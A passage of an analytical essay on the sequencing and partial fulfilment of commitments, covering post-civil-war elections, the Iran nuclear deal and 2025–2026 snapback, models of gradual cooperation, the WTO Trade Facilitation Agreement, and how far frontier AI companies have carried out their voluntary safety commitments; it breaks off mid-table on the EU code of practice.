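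Researchers compared elections that followed measures to accommodate former enemies, such as an amnesty or a guaranteed share of government posts, with elections that did not. An election could help peace last when the parties had carried out such measures first, but peace was much more likely to fail after an election without them.

Hold-up is one explanation, since a group that loses an election also loses much of its power to insist on promises the winner has not yet kept. If it already has an amnesty or a place in government, it has less to fear from losing. But parties that make concessions early may also be the ones most willing to keep the peace. Joshi and colleagues did not assign the order of steps at random, and statistical controls cannot fully remove this difference in intent.

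The finding also applies poorly to agreements between states. After a civil war, the parties have to live under one government, and a group that disarms may depend on its former enemy for protection. A state that signs a treaty normally keeps its own army and territory, and treaties have no close equivalent to an election that decides who governs both sides. Minsk II falls between the two kinds. Its special-status law and amnesty resemble accommodation before an election, but the dispute also concerned a foreign state's forces and border. The study offers at most tentative support for putting protections for the likely loser before any step that shifts power.

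### Iran's early steps and the American withdrawal

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on the two routes to a weapon, highly enriched uranium and plutonium (Erästö, *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Iran*), in exchange for relief from sanctions.

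The agreement annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* was designed to make the exchange as close to simultaneous as possible. Iran had to change its nuclear facilities first, but sanctions relief was due at the same time as the IAEA's report confirming the changes.

| Step | When | How easily the party could undo it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iran shipped about 11 tons of low-enriched uranium to Russia | December 2015 | It would have to enrich more uranium |
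| Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium | By January 2016 | It could reinstall machines from storage |
| Iran filled the core vessel of its Arak reactor with concrete | January 2016 | It could not use that vessel again |
| The United Nations, the European Union and the United States lifted or suspended nuclear sanctions | 16 January 2016 | The American president could restore his country's sanctions alone |

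Iran delivered first and received the relief on time, so there was no hold-up in January 2016. But Iran had taken steps that were slow or impossible to reverse in exchange for relief that a single government could largely take back. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and began to restore American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. These sanctions also threatened foreign companies, so many European firms left Iran even though their governments still supported the agreement.

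Trump objected to the terms of the deal, including the expiry dates of the limits and the lack of restrictions on missiles. The United States therefore withdrew by choice, after a change of government that no order of steps could have prevented. The order did affect how much each side lost, because the United States recovered its main concession within months, while Iran could not get its uranium back and had to rebuild its stock.

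Snapback could not help Iran either. Any participant could complain to the Security Council about another's serious failure to perform, but the penalty was always the return of UN sanctions on Iran, so an Iranian complaint against the United States might have brought those sanctions back.

### What the law allows after partial performance

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, if one state commits a material breach of a two-party treaty, the other may end the treaty or suspend it in whole or in part. A material breach is a repudiation that the Convention does not allow, or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose.

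The rules are stricter for treaties with more than two parties. The other parties may suspend or end the treaty if they all agree. A state specially affected by the breach may act alone to suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. A state may suspend its own obligations more widely only if the breach radically changes every party's position, as a secret weapons programme might under a disarmament treaty. The Convention also requires notice, normally of three months, and protects humanitarian rules from suspension.

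A party can therefore respond to partial performance by suspending part of its own obligations. Article 60 does not require it to suspend the same element that the other side breached. In a package of complementary elements, it could lawfully suspend one whose loss does more harm than the original breach.

Participants generally treated the Iran agreement as a political commitment, so Article 60 did not clearly apply. The agreement had its own dispute procedure, which took 35 days unless the participants extended it. A participant that still saw "significant non-performance" afterwards could "cease performing its commitments under this JCPOA in whole or in part". In a separate paragraph of the agreement, Iran stated that it would treat renewed American sanctions as grounds for doing the same.

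### Whether an answer in kind restores compliance

Iran waited a year after the American withdrawal and then reduced its compliance in stages. In May 2019 it announced that it would stop observing the limits on its stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water. In July it exceeded the limits of 300 kilograms of uranium and 3.67 per cent enrichment. In the following months it ignored limits on centrifuge research and resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground site. In January 2020 it dropped the remaining limits on its centrifuges. It called these steps reversible and at first continued to cooperate with inspectors.

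Iran wanted the European governments to make up for the trade it had lost. They set up a payment channel to get around American sanctions, but it completed only one transaction. In 2021 Iran began enriching to 20 per cent and then 60 per cent, and ended the additional inspections it had accepted under the agreement. Talks in 2021 and 2022 failed to revive the agreement but came close, so Iran's growing programme may have given it some leverage.

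Retaliating in kind is most likely to work when it hurts the party that broke its promise and stops once that party complies. It also helps if the parties agree on who broke the promise. Iran's response met none of these conditions. The United States had already left the agreement, so the response weakened a deal that the Europeans, Russia and China still wanted to keep. Iran considered its steps a lawful reply to American sanctions, but the European governments came to treat them as breaches that justified a reply of their own.

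The later steps were also harder to reverse. Iran could dilute or export its new uranium, but it could not undo what its engineers had learned from running better centrifuges. Cutting back inspections also made it harder to verify that Iran had returned to compliance. A party that wants to be able to repair the agreement should suspend something it can easily restore and keep verification in place.

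American restraint over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk worked better, but both sides were still keeping the central promise of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty at the time. Iran, by contrast, would have had to stay within its limits while the United States withheld most of what Iran had bargained for.

### Snapback in 2025

UN sanctions would normally return only if the Security Council voted to impose them, and Russia or China could veto that. Under snapback, once a participant reported significant non-performance, the Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, the old sanctions returned automatically, so a veto could end the relief but could not stop the sanctions from returning.

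Britain, France and Germany used this rule in August 2025, less than two months before it was due to expire. Reporter.gr's Greek article *Νέα πίεση στο Ιράν για το πυρηνικό πρόγραμμα* reports that they offered to delay the sanctions by up to six months if Iran restored full inspections and joined talks with the United States. The United States and Israel had bombed Iran's nuclear sites that June. An Iranian source said that Iran, in turn, would talk only if Washington first guaranteed not to attack during the negotiations.

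Iran and the Europeans did not reach a deal. According to L'Orient Today's *After the 'snapback'* (2025), Iran's president claimed that he had a preliminary agreement with the Europeans until the United States opposed it. The sanctions, which were meant to restore Iran's compliance, returned on 27 September and prompted Iran to reduce its compliance further. TRT World's *Iran's nuclear calculus in an unsettled Middle East* reports that Iran's foreign minister then treated new inspection arrangements as suspended.

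Snapback was legally automatic, but enforcing the sanctions still required cooperation. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* records that Russia said the Europeans had no right to use snapback because they had failed to meet their own commitments, and that both Russia and China rejected the sanctions as unlawful. The committee that supervises the sanctions had still not met a year after the Council re-established it, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026).

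The Council had also authorised a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions, but members never approved its candidates. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of its mandate. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that Britain insisted the sanctions still bound every UN member. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) mentions one possible substitute, a monitoring team of willing states like the one that replaced the UN panel on North Korea.

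In November 2026 Iran was still refusing access to its bombed sites. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), the IAEA did not know what had happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Snapback explains at most part of this, because Iran had suspended cooperation with inspectors after the June 2025 strikes, and the United States and Israel began a wider war in February 2026.

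### Who moves first in the 2026 talks

A 2026 exchange between Iran and the United States began with a step that was easy to reverse. Under a memorandum that Trump signed in June, the United States immediately let Iran sell its oil freely, and Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium, AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports. American officials had said the draft would waive the sanctions but not permanently end them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026).

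This order protected the United States, which could withdraw the waiver if Iran kept its uranium, but it gave Iran less protection if the United States reversed course after dilution. The arrangement broke down before anyone could test it. Vance announced that inspectors would return but had no timetable, while Iran's foreign ministry denied that the two sides had discussed any nuclear details. The two countries were soon exchanging strikes again.

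Iran then proposed a new sequence for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route where shipping was about 65 per cent below its pre-war level in mid-November. According to Fakti.bg's *Iran keeps plan to reopen the Strait of Hormuz on the table*, Iran's first version took seven days and a later one took two. In the two-day version, the United States would meet its commitments on the first day and Iran would open the strait on the second. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said even two hours could be enough. Iran's publicly stated demands include an end to the American naval blockade, relief from sanctions and access to frozen assets.

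A shorter interval reduces the risk to the United States, which could quickly resume a blockade or restore sanctions but could not recover money that Iran had spent. Iran could also close the strait again. Because most of the steps are reversible and would be only hours apart, the risk of hold-up in this part of the exchange would be small. The deadlock is therefore probably more about the terms than their order. On 1 December Trump said that the United States no longer needed a peace agreement. Three days later the head of Iran's security council insisted that the strait would stay closed until the United States met all seven of Iran's conditions, Russia's state news agency Sputnik reported in *Iran Will Not Make Concessions to US on Opening Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

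The order matters more for the nuclear programme. Sputnik's *Iran to Discuss Nuclear Deal With US After Reopening of Hormuz Strait* (2026) reports that Araghchi would leave it until after the strait has reopened. He says the enriched uranium will not leave the country, according to Mehr News' *Iran uranium reserves used in compatible with needs*, and Iran refuses inspections of the damaged sites until the war has definitively ended. Under this order, the United States would have to give up part of its economic pressure before it knew where the uranium was. European diplomats want inspections as a minimum condition for a breakthrough, according to Business Today's *Gulf states plan multipronged peace deal*. Iran fears that inspections would help the United States choose targets or assess bomb damage, so it would need a credible promise against further strikes before admitting inspectors.

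## Gradual rollout against adoption all at once

A party that fears going first can ask for smaller steps. Suppose A and B each owe the other ten units of something, such as weapons to dismantle or barriers to remove. Delivering a unit leaves the giver 1 worse off and the receiver 2 better off, so a completed exchange leaves each party 10 better off. If A delivers all ten units first, B is 10 better off keeping its own. B will deliver only if its later dealings with A are worth at least 10 to it and would end if it refused.

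Now suppose they exchange one unit at a time, with A going first in each round. If B refuses in round four, it saves 1 but loses a gain of 1 in each of the six remaining rounds. Round ten is the only round in which B has no further rounds to lose, and a later relationship worth 1 is enough to make it comply then. If they exchanged five units at a time, the relationship would have to be worth 5.

In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling recommended gradual rollout. He gave the example of two people who would each send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did. If they split the sum into many small gifts, each can test the other's good faith while risking only a small amount. *Giving Little by Little* (Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund, 2005) quotes his example at length.

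### The problem of the last step

Small steps fail if both parties know which step is the last and expect no dealings afterwards. If A and B are to deliver ten units each, one per round, with A going first, B gains nothing by delivering its tenth unit and so keeps it. A expects this and keeps its own tenth unit. Round nine is then the last round in which either might deliver, and B has no reason to deliver in it either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the parties exchange nothing. Dividing the exchange into a thousand smaller steps would not change this.

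A reward for finishing can prevent this, as the economists Marx and Matthews showed. In the version that Duffy and colleagues tested, three players have six chips each. A chip is worth 10 cents to a player who keeps it, but if she puts it in a common pot, all three players get 5 cents each. When the pot reaches 12 chips, each player also gets a bonus of 10 cents. If there is only one round, no player has reason to give more than two chips, even if that would complete the pot, so the pot can't reach 12 and the players give nothing. Over four rounds, they can each give one chip per round for as long as the others do. If the other two give their fourth chips, a player who gives hers ends with 90 cents, and one who keeps it ends with 85.

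Players in the laboratory gave more over four rounds than in one. But the bonus was not critical to whether groups completed the pot, and early contributions stayed high even when players could not see what others had given. People evidently do not reason backwards from the last round as strictly as the theory assumes, though governments with professional advisers may come closer. In a package of complementary elements, the last element can serve as the bonus if it makes the earlier ones much more valuable.

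### Why irreversible cooperation grows slowly

An exchange with no last step can also avoid unravelling. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) studies two parties that can increase their cooperation in every period but never reduce it. Disarmament is close to this case because complex weapons are hard to rebuild.

A party that cannot undo its own steps can punish the other for cheating only by refusing to take more of them. If both parties moved to full cooperation at once, neither would have any further steps to withhold, so each would do better by not moving while the other did. Some cooperation must therefore always remain for later, and the level of cooperation rises in every period but never quite reaches its limit.

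The ten-unit exchange illustrates this if the parties can divide the units and deliver at the same time in each period. Suppose each party gives the next period a weight, *δ*, of 0.8. On the fastest path that both will follow, each delivers 3.75 units in the first period, 2.34 in the second and 1.46 in the third, with each delivery 62.5 per cent of the one before. Each unit delivered secures 0.625 units from the partner in the next period, which are worth 1.25 when they arrive and exactly 1 today. After five periods each party has delivered just over nine of its ten units, without relying on any later relationship. If *δ* were 0.5 or less, neither would deliver anything.

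When each further step costs more than the last, cooperation also stops short of the best level. In one of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, a party cooperating at level *c* incurs a cost of *c*²/2 in each period and gives its partner a benefit of *c*. The best level for both is 1. When *δ* is 0.8, the best path they can sustain starts at 0.4, and each later level is 0.4 + *c*²/1.6, where *c* is the previous level.

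| Period | Level of cooperation | Share of the possible gain (per cent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 | 64 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 75 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 80 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 86 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 90 |
| Limit | 0.80 | 96 |

The limit is 0.8 because above that level a party taking a small step loses more than 0.8 per unit, while an equal step by its partner in the next period is worth only 0.8 per unit today. Each step would have to be larger than the last to make up for the loss, and the steps cannot keep growing for long. Even so, the parties lose more from the slow start than from the limit.

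Some freedom to reverse a step makes cooperation easier. In an extension of the model, Lockwood and Thomas let each party reduce its cooperation slightly. This makes cheating more tempting, but it also makes the punishment harsher, and the second effect is larger. In an experiment by Kurzban and colleagues, which Duffy and colleagues summarise, players instead gave more when they could not take their gifts back. But those players had only 90 seconds, and a gift that someone can withdraw in the last second gives others little assurance, whereas the model's parties deal with each other indefinitely.

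Tariff cuts are easy to reverse, yet governments also make them gradually. Chisik (1998) attributes this to the investments that follow a cut. Firms build factories to serve the partner's market, and those factories would lose much of their value if the agreement collapsed. Each cut therefore increases the losses from breaking the agreement, which makes a deeper cut safe at the next stage.

### Small steps and long delays

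Small steps can follow one another quickly. Lockwood and Thomas find that the loss from gradualism disappears as the periods become very short. Ten steps in ten weeks can protect the party that goes first about as well as ten steps in ten years, provided each side can check one delivery before making the next. The speed of the rollout then depends on how long verification takes.

Delay matters most when the problem grows quickly. Suppose the elements of a package prevent damage only when all are in force, and a rollout takes four years. The total damage during the rollout is 4 if the damage stays at 1 a year, but 15 if it starts at 1 and doubles every year. In the second case, the parties might reasonably accept a greater risk of being cheated in order to finish sooner. They could also put the largest steps first, as in the ten-unit path, whereas the textile phase-out left the largest step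 until last.

### The option to turn back

A government may want to introduce reforms gradually because it does not know whether they will work. Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, model large economic reforms with uncertain results, with eastern Europe in mind. They show that a gradual package can be easier to start than a "big bang", in which a government introduces every reform at once.

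Gradual rollout can make a reform worth trying even when adopting it all at once would not be worthwhile. In an invented example, a two-part reform is equally likely to be worth 8 or −12. Reversing the whole reform means a loss of 10, but reversing only the first part means a loss of 3. Going in two steps loses 1 through delay, but the first step reveals whether the reform will work. If a failed reform is reversed, the expected value is −1 for adoption all at once and 1.5 for gradual rollout.

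| Method | If it works | If it fails | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both parts at once, then reverse if necessary | 8 | −10 | −1 |
| First part, then finish or reverse | 7 | −3 | 2 |

Voters who judge the reform by its average outcome would reject it all at once but accept it in steps. Gradual rollout has this advantage only if the first part teaches voters something about the second. Otherwise, they would bear the delay and be no better informed.

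When the parts are complementary, carrying out the first can then give voters a reason to finish. Suppose the first part, left on its own, is worth −5. Once it is in force, voters can finish the reform, reverse the first part and lose 3, or stop halfway and lose 5. None would stop halfway, and they would finish even a reform that turned out to be worth −2, because reversing the first part would lose them more. A gradual rollout can therefore lead voters to accept a package that they would have refused if they had known its value at the start. Reformers may see this as an advantage, but voters may not.

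Investment can also make a reform harder to reverse. If a government introduces a reform all at once, businesses may wait to see whether it survives before investing. The 1993 version of *The Design of Reform Packages Under Uncertainty* argues that gradualism may reduce the value of waiting, so that businesses invest sooner and a reversal becomes less likely.

### Winners who prefer to stop

The argument that nobody would stop halfway assumes that stopping hurts the people who decide. *Winners Take All* (Hellman 1998) argues that after the fall of communism it often did not. Managers bought oil and gas at low state prices and sold them abroad at world prices. Bankers made money from distorted financial markets, and local officials shared in the profits of local monopolies. These people opposed the next reform because it would have removed the distortions they profited from, but they did not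 want to restore the old system either.

Earlier theories predicted that the main resistance would come from people who lost their jobs or savings and then voted the reformers out. Voters did remove several reforming governments, but most of the reforms stayed. Hellman counts only two small reversals in the World Bank's reform scores between 1989 and 1994, in Bulgaria and Slovakia. His own table also shows dips in Poland and Lithuania, so his claim is slightly too strong. Still, none of the four countries abandoned its reforms.

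He divides 19 postcommunist countries into four groups by how far they had freed prices, trade and private business, leaving out those affected by war. He measures how uneven each country's reforms were by the variance of its scores in nine areas of reform, as rated by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. The table gives the average for each group.

| Group | Unevenness of reform | Rise in inequality (per cent) | Output in 1993–94 (late 1980s = 100) |
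| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced reformers | 0.27 | 18 | 83 |
| High intermediate | 0.74 | 43 | 65 |
| Low intermediate | 0.59 | 53 | 57 |
| Slow reformers | 0.17 | 30 | 72 |

Countries that reformed only partway did worst on both inequality and output. In Russia, the share of income going to the richest fifth rose by 20 percentage points. These results fit the argument that partial reform can be worse than either full reform or very little, as in the Soviet price reform of the late 1980s.

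Hellman acknowledges that such data cannot establish causes, and the figures for single countries fit the pattern less well than the averages do. Slovenia and Kazakhstan both scored 0.36 on Hellman's measure of how uneven reforms were, but Slovenia kept 84 per cent of its output and Kazakhstan kept 57. Albania had the most uneven reforms, at 1.25, and kept 74 per cent. Among the slow reformers, the share of output kept ranged from 56 per cent in Ukraine to 89 in Uzbekistan. Distance from western markets and dependence on Soviet trade could explain some of these differences.

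His political evidence is also correlational, but it counts against the view that reformers need protection from voters. By the end of 1995, the advanced reformers had changed leaders 3.6 times on average, compared with once for the slow reformers. Countries with stronger political rights had gone further with reform (a correlation of 0.78). Hellman's explanation is that people who lose from a half-finished reform can restrain the winners if they have a share of power.

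Dewatripont and Roland advise governments to order reforms so that each one creates supporters for the next. The winners Hellman describes supported the first reform but opposed the second. Whether the advice works depends on how the early winners make their money. An exporter who gains from a tariff cut will probably want customs reform as well, but a trader who profits from the gap between a free price and a controlled one will not want the controlled price freed.

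### Starting with a few members

A rollout can also bring in members gradually. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, recommends starting with a few committed states and admitting others later, as they become willing to accept deep commitments. According to the paper, researchers had asked why states want formal cooperation but had paid less attention to how quickly and in what order an organisation admits them.

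Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their reasoning with an example of eleven states, ordered from the keenest to cut pollution to the most reluctant. If all eleven vote on one limit for everyone, the sixth state's preference wins, because it is in the middle. If only the five keenest join, the third state's stricter preference wins.

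Gilligan replies that the trade-off between breadth and depth comes from requiring every member to adopt the same policy. Suppose five states would each cut pollution by 45 units, and six others would each cut by no more than 10. The highest single target all eleven would sign is 10 units each, for a total cut of 110. The five alone would cut 225. With a separate target for each group, all eleven can join and cut 285 in total, and the reluctant states do not weaken the commitments of the keen ones.

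Many agreements let members' policies differ. The Montreal Protocol permitted its members different levels of ozone-depleting chemicals, and the Kyoto Protocol gave industrial countries different limits on greenhouse gases. The GATT began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60 per cent of the world's market economies, and soon admitted India, one of the most protectionist. Gilligan accepts that the trade-off remains where members must share one policy, as with a common currency.

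His model leaves out leakage. Where factories can move, a lenient target for one member may undermine a strict target for another. A small club has the same problem, because outsiders have no target at all. An agreement with different targets for its members therefore looks better than a small club in most cases, but only if the lenient targets tighten on an agreed timetable, since partial cooperation otherwise becomes permanent.

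Later researchers have found the choice less simple than either side suggested. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, argue that an agreement can be deep in some respects and shallow in others, so a single scale of depth is misleading. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, expect large groups to settle for shallower terms in their first trade agreement but not in follow-up ones. In the model in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, a small coalition can grow over time, and broad, shallow agreements don't last as long as narrow, deep ones.

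### The Trade Facilitation Agreement

The WTO's agreement on customs procedures combines wide membership with separate timetables. Members concluded it in 2013, while the rest of the Doha Round was stuck, and it took effect on 22 February 2017, after two-thirds of them had ratified it. Its measures include publishing customs rules online and processing documents before goods arrive. Developed countries had to apply every measure from the first day, while each developing country set its own timetable by sorting the measures into three categories.

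| Category | When the country must apply the measure |
| --- | --- |
| A | When the agreement took effect, or a year later for the least developed countries |
| B | On a later date that the country chooses |
| C | On a later date that the country chooses, once it has received help to build the necessary capacity |

Every measure had to go into one of the categories, so no country could leave a measure out permanently. Countries also had to replace their first estimates with definite dates. For category C, most developing countries had until August 2019 to do so, and the least developed had until August 2022. But the agreement set no latest date for carrying out the measures.

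A country that expects to miss a date must warn the other members beforehand. It receives a first extension automatically if it asks for no more than 18 months, or three years if it is a least developed country. It can also move a measure from category B to category C if it finds it needs help. If it still lacks the capacity to carry out the measure after using these procedures, an expert group examines its case. Other members cannot bring a formal dispute against a least developed country over a category B or C measure until eight years after that country applies it.

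The WTO bases its implementation rates on the categories and dates that countries report. A category A measure counts as implemented once it is due, because the country declared itself ready. In categories B and C, the rate rises as the chosen dates pass. A country that chose late dates will therefore have a low rate while on schedule, and one that chose early dates may have a high rate even if lorries still queue at its border. Because the rates show what countries have promised to have done by now, judging the agreement's effect would require other evidence, such as customs clearance times.

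The design also had an unusually easy problem to solve, because a country that speeds up its own border procedures saves its traders money whatever its neighbours do, and so has little reason to free ride. The agreement shows that members can accept very different timetables within a single set of rules, but it is much weaker evidence that self-chosen dates would work for a commitment that mainly benefits other countries.

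### What keeps a rollout from stalling

A date is useful only if it applies to something that matters to the other parties, and most of the early dates in the textile phase-out did not. A party that sets its own dates, as in categories B and C, can also postpone the costly measures without breaking any rule.

When nobody can predict how long a step will take, the parties can use a trigger, which makes one step due when another is complete. This can spread a delay from one part of a package to another, as when slow work on North Korea's new reactors also put off full inspections. Making inspections due at the agreed stage of construction or by a fixed year, whichever came first, would have limited this delay. The party that gains from delay should not decide whether a trigger's condition has been met.

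When a country needs funding to carry out a step, the money has to arrive first. The Montreal Protocol's fund gave developing countries less reason to say they could not comply. Under the Trade Facilitation Agreement, donors promised help on terms to be agreed, but no fixed amount. A category C measure, which a developing country commits to carry out only after it has had extra time and received help, can therefore stall without either side breaking a promise.

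A gradual rollout also needs a consequence for stopping partway, which is hard to impose if the waiting party has already delivered everything it promised. By the time the last textile quotas were due to end, most developing countries could no longer withhold the patent rules they had accepted in exchange. The quotas still ended on time, perhaps because the WTO could have authorised retaliation against other goods through its dispute procedure.

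The parties can also agree that the early steps will lapse if the later ones do not follow. Suppose a company earns 4 a year from a half-finished reform and would earn 1 from a finished one. It has reason to block the second step, but if doing so also ended the first, it would earn nothing, so it would do better to support the second. The threat is credible only if the parties are able and willing to reverse the first step. If that step already brings most of them large benefits, they will probably extend the deadline, and the company can expect them to.

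## AI safety commitments that companies have carried out in part

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have signed several packages of safety commitments since 2023. Most of these packages set few deadlines and imposed no penalty for stopping partway.

| Commitments | Reach | Companies that signed | Main elements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, 2023 | National | 16 | Eight promises on testing, security, public reporting and research |
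| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 2024 | International | 20 | A published safety framework with limits on severe risks |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | European Union | More than 20, but xAI signed only one chapter | Chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security |
| White House accord, 2026 | National | 6 | Internal controls and three layers of checks on them |

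The two White House packages are national because the American government alone arranged them, although a few foreign companies signed in 2023. The EU code helps companies comply with a law that applies to anyone offering general-purpose models in the 27 member states. The British and South Korean governments arranged the Seoul commitments, and companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed them. The Seoul text (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024) repeats nearly everything on the 2023 White House list, so the record of those national promises is also relevant to this international package.

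Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign the commitments at the Seoul summit. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of domestic commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds much of the same language in both. But the Seoul commitments centre on red lines for severe risks and what a company will do if a model crosses them, while the Chinese commitments focus more on data security and open-source models. A company can therefore join a similar package without accepting the part that would restrict it most.

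### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024. They promised to test their models by simulating attacks and misuse (known as red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated content, report publicly on their models, study risks to society and apply AI to major social problems. The White House did not set up a system to monitor the companies.

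In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

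The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13.3 per cent. Results for individual indicators varied even more.

| Indicator | Companies that met it (of 16) |
| --- | --- |
| Reported what their models can do | 16 |
| Joined a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Shared information with other companies | 9 |
| Shared information with the government | 2 |
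| Tested for every type of risk on the list | 2 |
| Had a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Supported efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero, and none met more than two of the three indicators. (The paper's results section gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but with those scores the average could not exceed 21 per cent.) The second-lowest average was 34 per cent, for rewarding people who report flaws. Labelling AI-generated content had the highest average, 92 per cent, partly because companies that make no audio or images received the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 per cent.

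The main problem with this method is that it counts undisclosed work as not done. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company that protects its weights well may keep the details secret to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories also develop few models of their own and so have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so others could probably disclose more. This is a fair criticism of companies that did not disclose their work, but it does not show that they failed to protect their weights.

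The scores can also be too generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The 53 per cent is best understood as the share of promised actions that companies had publicly documented, and the share they had carried out could be higher or lower.

The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the early signatories' existing practices better. If so, some high scores reflect what companies would have done anyway, as Downs and colleagues argued about states that comply with treaties.

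### Safety frameworks after Seoul

In the Seoul commitments, each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would assess severe risks, which risks it would treat as intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

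Sixteen companies agreed in May 2024 to publish AI safety frameworks, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Around the deadline for publishing them, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI, and a draft from xAI.

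The other nine signatories had not published the promised framework. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing comparable. A later version of METR's list adds Nvidia, bringing the number of signatories with a framework to 12 of 20. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still counts eight without one, including all three Chinese signatories.

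Publishing a framework did not necessarily fulfil the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework. That framework came third, with 24 per cent.

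The scoring criteria were adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so a low score is not necessarily a breach of the Seoul commitments. Companies scored badly on having a senior risk officer, for example, but they had not promised to appoint one. Other low scores relate more closely to what the companies promised in Seoul.

| What companies promised at Seoul | What the frameworks contained |
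| --- | --- |
| Risk thresholds that allow a breach to be recognised | All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining the risk they would accept, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" |
| An account of how they would reduce risks | Companies often promised to develop safeguards later, and said little about preventing loss of control over AI systems |
| No development or deployment if risks stay above the thresholds | Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing development |
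| Clear roles and responsibilities | It was often unclear who would make the final decision or could veto it |

xAI's draft framework included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the company released its Grok 4 model, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, but Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

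By 2026 the leading companies had written fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assessed nine companies on evidence available up to 3 June. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but an outside panel of seven experts assigned the grades. Anthropic received a B− for safety frameworks, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Mistral and Z.ai, which had both signed at Seoul, had still not published a framework almost 16 months after the deadline.

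Some of the fuller frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. These changes left the strongest promise made at Seoul less secure, even though the frameworks had become more detailed.

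### Signing one chapter of the EU code

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Companies can sign its three chapters separately.

| Chapter | What it covers | Which developers it concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
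| Transparency | Technical information for regulators and for businesses that build on a model | All developers of general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open-source ones |
| Copyright | A policy for respecting copyright when collecting training data | All developers of general-purpose models |
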